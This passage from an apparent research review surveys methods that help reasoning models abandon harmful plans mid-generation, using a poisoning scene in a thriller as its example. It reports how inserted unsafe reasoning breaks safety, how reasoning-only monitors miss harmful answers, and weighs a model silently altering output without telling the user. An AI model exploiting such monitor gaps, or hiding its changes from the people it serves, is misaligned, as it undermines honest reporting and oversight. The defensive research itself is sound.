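Whatever method a developer uses to train the model to change course, someone has to decide how the change should read in the text. Suppose the aunt starts to answer at token 2,930 and the model changes course at token 2,960, after she has named the substance but before she gives the dose. The chapter could continue in at least three ways.

1. *Abrupt refusal.* "He would have needed [substance], and the amount is I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The chapter ends there.
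2. *Visible change of mind.* She names [substance]. A short note to the novelist explains that the story will leave out the rest because it could work in real life. The scene then resumes with the aunt sending her nephew home.
3. *Silent return to character and consequence.* She names [substance] and stops. Her nephew is leaning forward in her brother's chair, and he has found a pencil. She asks what he wants it for. He has no answer, and that night she moves the keys to the cabinet.

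The first resembles the output of recovery training and *Course-Correction*, and the second resembles SafeRI's transitions. Safe-completion training could produce the third, because its graders are given only the prompt and the final response and have no reason to mark down a good scene.

| | Abrupt refusal | Visible change | Silent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tokens left standing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
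| What the novelist learns | The model objected to something | What it left out and why | Nothing |
| The chapter | Unfinished | Complete, with an interruption | Complete |
| Cost of a false alarm | The rest of the chapter | A puzzling note | A line or two of dialogue |

None of the three removes the name of the substance, but they differ in whether the novelist learns that the name is a problem. With a silent return, she may well publish it, since nothing in the scene gives her a reason to question it. She would learn of the problem from the note, but a malicious reader would also learn from it that the name is real.

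The silent version is clearly better in quality. It may also be the safest way to continue, because the aunt's suspicion settles the nephew's question within the plot. If the model adds a note instead, the question is still unanswered in the story, and the model may return to it two pages later.

Whether the silent version is honest depends on what the novelist asked for. She asked for a tense chapter and got one, and writers often choose what their characters will not say. The model has told her nothing false. If she had asked for an accurate method and the model had left it out without telling her, she could reasonably feel misled. If she later asks why the aunt stopped, the model should tell her the truth.

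The developers' documents give some support to openness. OpenAI's helpfulness score gives credit for "transparent, well-reasoned refusals", and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the company wants to maximize users' autonomy as far as that is safe and feasible. These general principles don't settle what a model should do in the middle of a story. In OpenAI's controlled comparison, human reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. They compared whole answers to requests about illegal activity, so their preference is only indirect evidence against the abrupt refusal, and it doesn't show which of the other two is better.

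The strongest argument against silent correction is probably that nobody can see its mistakes. Writers complained about Google AI Studio because they saw their text disappear. If a model quietly steers every fictional poisoner, burglar and arsonist away from saying anything specific, its fiction will become vaguer, and neither the writers nor the developer may realize why. A developer who trains silent corrections would need to record them, for instance by logging each time a SafeRI-style adapter switches on, and have people read a sample.

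In the pharmacist's chapter, the timing of the change matters most. If the model changes course before the aunt has said anything usable, there is nothing to disclose, and changing course silently makes for better writing. If it does so after she has named the substance, it could still finish the scene in character and add a sentence below the chapter suggesting that the novelist replace the name with an invented one.

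## Correcting the hidden reasoning before the answer is written

A reasoning model writes its hidden reasoning, or chain of thought, before its answer, so it can change course before the novelist sees any of the chapter.

For the thriller, the reasoning might contain a plan in which the pharmacist finds the glass, works out the crime and gives her nephew the real dose. The model can notice that the dose would work outside the story and plan a different scene. The novelist then loses no text, because the software has nothing to delete.

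Drift can also begin in the reasoning. A model may work out the real dose while planning a convincing plot. The dose then stays in the prefix for the whole chapter, and the model only has to copy it.

### How much the reasoning decides

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open models and found that the reasoning partly determines whether a model refuses. When they held the reasoning constant, the outcome varied much less. In the distilled models among them, which had been trained on a stronger model's outputs, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could determine the outcome.

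Peng and colleagues tested this by moving reasoning from one model to another. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. When the other four models had to continue from the first 200 words of the least safe model's reasoning, their share of safe answers fell by 36% on average. The largest model's share fell from 72% to 35%.

Reasoning from the safest model raised the share of safe answers by 92% on average, but this figure depends heavily on the weakest model, which went from 14% to 51%. In percentage points, the loss of 21 and the gain of 20 were about the same size.

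More reasoning doesn't always make a model safer. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared Qwen-3 models with their reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made mid-sized models safer, but it increased risk in the smallest model and in the largest, which has 235 billion parameters.

### Practice at overriding bad reasoning

Standard RL rewards good answers but gives a model little deliberate practice at recovering from bad reasoning. In October 2025, Peng and colleagues introduced RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling) to provide that practice.

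For about half of the safety-related training prompts, the model's reasoning begins with 500 words from another model. This inserted text leads toward compliance when the prompt is harmful and toward refusal when it is harmless. In one published example, someone asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, and the inserted text describes the request as unsafe. The trained model continues from that text but ends up explaining how to stop the process.

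The reward depends only on the final answer, and training adjusts only the tokens that the model wrote after the inserted text. The model writes 16 continuations for each prompt, and each gets a training weight

A = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose a safe answer earns 1 and an unsafe one earns 0. If four of the 16 continuations recover, those four each get a weight of +1.73 and the other 12 each get −0.58. If none recovers, RECAP discards the group and the model learns nothing from it. The method therefore needs models that can already recover occasionally.

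The training set had 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems without inserted reasoning. The researchers trained two distilled models and compared RECAP with SFT and standard RL on the same data. The table shows the percentage of safe answers in the first four rows, harmless requests answered in the fifth, and correct solutions in the last two:

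| Test | Llama-8B, original | Standard RL | RECAP | Qwen-14B, original | Standard RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same with unsafe reasoning inserted | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| FORTRESS, disguised requests | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
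| XSTest, harmless requests | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| MATH500 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

RECAP helped most when the reasoning had already gone wrong or the purpose of the request was hidden. Standard RL left little room for improvement on direct requests. SFT on the same data produced less safe models than RECAP in every safety test. Training the larger model on STAR-1, a separate set of SFT examples, brought it within about a point of RECAP on FORTRESS, but it answered only 86.4% of the harmless XSTest requests.

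The method works only if the inserted reasoning is unsafe. When the researchers inserted safe reasoning instead, the model did worse than with standard RL, probably because it could earn the reward by following along. The model also needed practice at starting its own reasoning. Inserting unsafe reasoning for every harmful prompt made it less safe than inserting it for only some.

When the RECAP model continued from inserted unsafe reasoning, 69% of its first self-corrections came after the first quarter of the reasoning it wrote itself, and 12% came in the last quarter, so it wasn't just reacting to the end of the inserted text. In another test, the researchers replaced the entire reasoning with unsafe text, so the model had to go straight to its answer. RECAP's answers were still safe in 98.1% of cases for the smaller model and 96.5% for the larger one, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% for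 standard RL.

That second result suggests that RECAP also taught the models to reject bad reasoning while writing the visible answer. But the requests were harmful, so the models could succeed by refusing from the first token. The pharmacist's chapter would instead require the model to ignore one part of its plan and follow the rest.

### Learning from its own mistakes

RECAP's inserted reasoning comes from other models, whose mistakes may differ from those of the model in training. *Self-ReSET* (May 2026) describes a method in which the model practises on its own mistakes instead. RLBF does something similar for the visible answer.

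The method repeats four steps during training:

1. The model reasons about a prompt, and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard checks the reasoning for signs of harm.
2. If the monitor flags two tokens in a row, the software cuts the reasoning at the first flagged token and stores everything up to that point.
3. The model later starts from the stored text and writes 16 continuations.
4. A safe answer to a harmful request earns a reward of 1, as does a safe answer to a harmless request that isn't a refusal. Everything else earns 0.

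The store holds only the latest 256 cases. As the model improves and its mistakes change, new cases replace the old ones.

There is a good reason to expect practice on a model's own mistakes to transfer better. Let d(s) be the share of the model's unsafe reasoning that takes form s, and R(s) the chance that it recovers from that form. The share that ends in a harmful answer is then

Σ d(s) · [1 − R(s)]

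Training a model on another model's mistakes improves its recovery rate, R(s), for the kinds of unsafe reasoning the other model produces. The model being trained may rarely produce those kinds itself, so their d(s) may be small. Suppose a model makes excuses for the user in 90% of its unsafe reasoning and complies bluntly in the other 10%. If training raises recovery from blunt compliance from 20% to 95% but leaves recovery from excuses at 20%, overall recovery rises only from 20% to 27.5%.

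In a published example of the first kind of mistake, a user asks the trained model for a way to deceive a breathalyzer. In its reasoning, the model first writes that the request is concerning, then that the user may be a student. It later writes that the wording looks like a trick, and it refuses.

The researchers tested recovery by having models continue from unsafe reasoning of different lengths, which the models had generated on WildJailbreak prompts. The table shows the percentage of safe answers:

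| Model | Training | 50 tokens | 250 tokens | 750 tokens | All the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B | RECAP | 38.9 | 21.4 | 17.6 | 14.5 |
| | Self-ReSET | 74.8 | 55.0 | 44.3 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | RECAP | 72.4 | 56.9 | 43.1 | 40.7 |
| | Self-ReSET | 82.1 | 76.4 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | RECAP | 60.4 | 45.3 | 39.6 | 40.6 |
| | Self-ReSET | 87.7 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 81.1 |

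Self-ReSET did better at every length and lost a smaller proportion of its safety as the unsafe reasoning grew. The researchers describe its recovery as stable at different depths, which is fair for Qwen3-8B, but Qwen-7B lost nearly half of its safe answers. This may be because training always restarts from the first flagged token, so the model gets no deliberate practice at recovering hundreds of tokens later.

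The comparison favours Self-ReSET because the test uses the kind of mistakes it trained on. RECAP had scored above 98% when the reasoning came from another model, which was closer to how RECAP was trained. A fairer test has each model write all of its own reasoning. On ordinary WildJailbreak prompts, Self-ReSET raised the share of safe answers from 74.9% to 91.3% for Qwen-7B and from 80.2% to 95.1% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 93.0% to 94.6% for Llama-8B. It also answered slightly more harmless XSTest requests than RECAP on all three models, and matched or beat RECAP on AIME 2024.

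These results are good evidence for the method as a whole, but they can't show how much the source of the mistakes matters. RECAP inserts a fixed 500 words, whereas Self-ReSET stops at the first sign of harm, which may be an easier place to recover from. The researchers also had to reproduce RECAP because its code wasn't available. In Peng and colleagues' own experiments, changing which family of models wrote the inserted reasoning made almost no difference. Running Self-ReSET with another model's mistakes, cut at the same point, would show how much their source matters.

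Another test, which is closer to drift, uses reasoning in which the harmful purpose enters gradually and looks mild. Self-ReSET gave safe answers in 23.5% of cases on Qwen-7B and 37% on Llama-8B, compared with 2% and 10.5% for RECAP. The relative improvement is large, but most answers were still harmful.

Gradual harm would also cause problems for the monitor that collects the training cases. On 2,935 pieces of reasoning from WildJailbreak, 94% of the monitor's alarms were correct according to GPT-4o. But about 88% of the pieces were unsafe, so even random alarms would have been correct about 88% of the time. The published counts imply that the monitor caught only 65% of the unsafe pieces and flagged about 30% of the safe ones. Unsafe story plans would be much rarer, so with the same error rates, most of the training cases would start from harmless plans.

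### A short phrase at the right moment

SafeThink tries to correct the reasoning without any training. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues presented it in February 2026 in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, for models that take both images and text. A separate safety model scores the reasoning after each step on a scale from −1 to 1. If the score is below 0, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and has the reasoning model rewrite the step.

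The researchers chose the phrase by testing several candidates. "Wait, think again" didn't work, apparently because the model needs an explicit reference to safety. With the chosen phrase, two attempts at the next step could be enough to reach the threshold, but without it, even the best of 20 fell short. The models could still reason safely, but in these contexts they almost never did so unprompted.

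On six models and four sets of adversarial prompts, SafeThink generally reduced the attack success rate by 30 to 60 percentage points. An attack counted as successful if any of three responses contained harmful material in either the reasoning or the answer. LlamaV-o1's rate fell from 63.3% to 5.7% on one set, and R1-Onevision's fell from 69.1% to 5.7% on another. Average accuracy on a visual mathematics test stayed at 63.5%, and responses took about 0.3 seconds longer. A stricter threshold of 0.3 lowered R1-Onevision's accuracy from 65.0% to 61.4%.

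Ghosal and colleagues then let the software intervene only in the first few steps. In three combinations of model and test set, most of the benefit came within the first three steps, and often within two. They suggest that harmful intent forms early under such prompts and that later steps only elaborate on it.

This finding is unlikely to hold for late drift. Suppose the model plans the thriller in twelve steps and first writes a real dose in the ninth. If the safety model checked only the first three steps, it would find nothing to flag, and the system would never intervene. Full SafeThink checks every step, so it could still intervene at the ninth.

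A few steps of correction might also be enough if they come right after the drift starts, even if it starts late in the reasoning. The experiment can't show this, because its prompts were harmful from the beginning. The results for Self-ReSET suggest that waiting much longer makes recovery harder, at least for some models. It's also unclear how "Wait, think safely" would affect a plan for a novel. In the published examples it leads to a refusal, but the novelist needs the plan to continue with a different ninth step.

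### From a clean plan to a clean story

Even perfect reasoning leaves most of a long story undecided, because a plan might be 300 tokens long and the chapter 4,000. For example, the plan "The nephew asks how it was done, and his aunt tells him" is harmless, but a chapter that follows it could include the dose or leave it out.

In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how often harmless reasoning leads to a harmful answer. They gave 15 models about 41,000 prompts each, and two language models graded the reasoning and the answer separately. Depending on the model, 0.03% to 1.69% of prompts led to a seriously harmful answer after reasoning without serious harm. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 0.11%, or about 45 prompts. In six models, this was more common than harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer.

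One of their examples comes close to drift. A user asked for recipes that could exist in the video game *Half-Life 2*. In its reasoning, the model, GLM-Z1-9B, discussed the game's setting and sorted the recipes into categories such as medical supplies and combat items. Its answer then gave ingredients and assembly steps for real improvised weapons. The prompt came from a safety-testing pool, but its wording is innocent. A monitor that read only the reasoning could easily have missed the problem.

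Li and colleagues also steered three models' activations towards safety. On held-out test prompts, this cut MiMo-7B's cases of harmful reasoning by 77% but its harmful answers by only 24%. Other models improved more evenly, so less harmful reasoning can help, but the benefit doesn't always carry over to the answers.

A correction made in the reasoning may not carry over to the answer, even when the model recognizes the harm. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to estimate how strongly a model's activations pointed towards refusal. In poorly aligned models, the signal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. Disabling 3% of the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reduced attack success below 10%. These findings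 are about refusals, so the drop may not occur when a model has planned a safe scene.

Developers can reward answers for following the reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* gives full marks for logical consistency only if every argument and conclusion in the answer follows from the reasoning. That rule suits factual questions, but most details in a story don't appear in its plan. A narrower rule would work better for the thriller. If the plan says the aunt never reveals the dose, the grader could check only whether she reveals it in the finished chapter.

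Planning a long text before writing it seems to improve the writing. In *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), models trained with RL to think first initially scored lower for writing quality than models that answered directly, but eventually overtook them. A developer could presumably add safety to the rewards for planning, which would encourage the model to decide in advance which details to leave vague.

### Thinking again between scenes

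A model that returns to its reasoning during the chapter can check what it has actually written. *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to alternate between private reasoning and visible parts of an answer:

response = think₁, answer₁, think₂, answer₂, …

AI agents that use software tools can work similarly. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), the agent reasons at every turn and can add a separate safety assessment before it calls a tool. The equivalent for a story would be a brief assessment before each scene.

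If the model paused at the start and then every 500 tokens, writing 60 tokens of reasoning each time, a 4,000-token chapter would need 480 extra tokens, or 12%. But the pause at token 3,000 would come too late, because the aunt has already begun to answer. If the model paused at each turn in the plot instead, it could pause right after the nephew's question, before it had written anything harmful.

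In *Asynchronous Reasoning*, Yakushev, Babina and colleagues (2025) let existing models reason and write an answer at the same time, without further training. The reasoning and the answer can each draw on the other as they grow. After every paragraph of reasoning, or every 20 tokens if that comes sooner, the software prompts the model to judge whether its reasoning is far enough ahead for it to keep writing. If the model gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the answer pauses while the reasoning continues.

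Yakushev and colleagues suggest using this to consider risks in the background and hold back harmful text. They had adversarial requests in mind, but the same pause could work after the nephew's question. The model would have to check something more specific, such as whether the next paragraph would help a reader poison someone, and get the answer right. The researchers acknowledge that models don't always pause at the right times.

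RECAP's training could be adapted to these pauses. In examples that start from the nephew's question, developers could insert reasoning in favor of giving an accurate dose because it would make the scene more convincing. The model would be rewarded only if it rejected this reasoning and finished the scene without the dose. In other examples, the inserted reasoning would be in favor of abandoning a harmless chapter because it mentions poison, and the model would have to keep writing.
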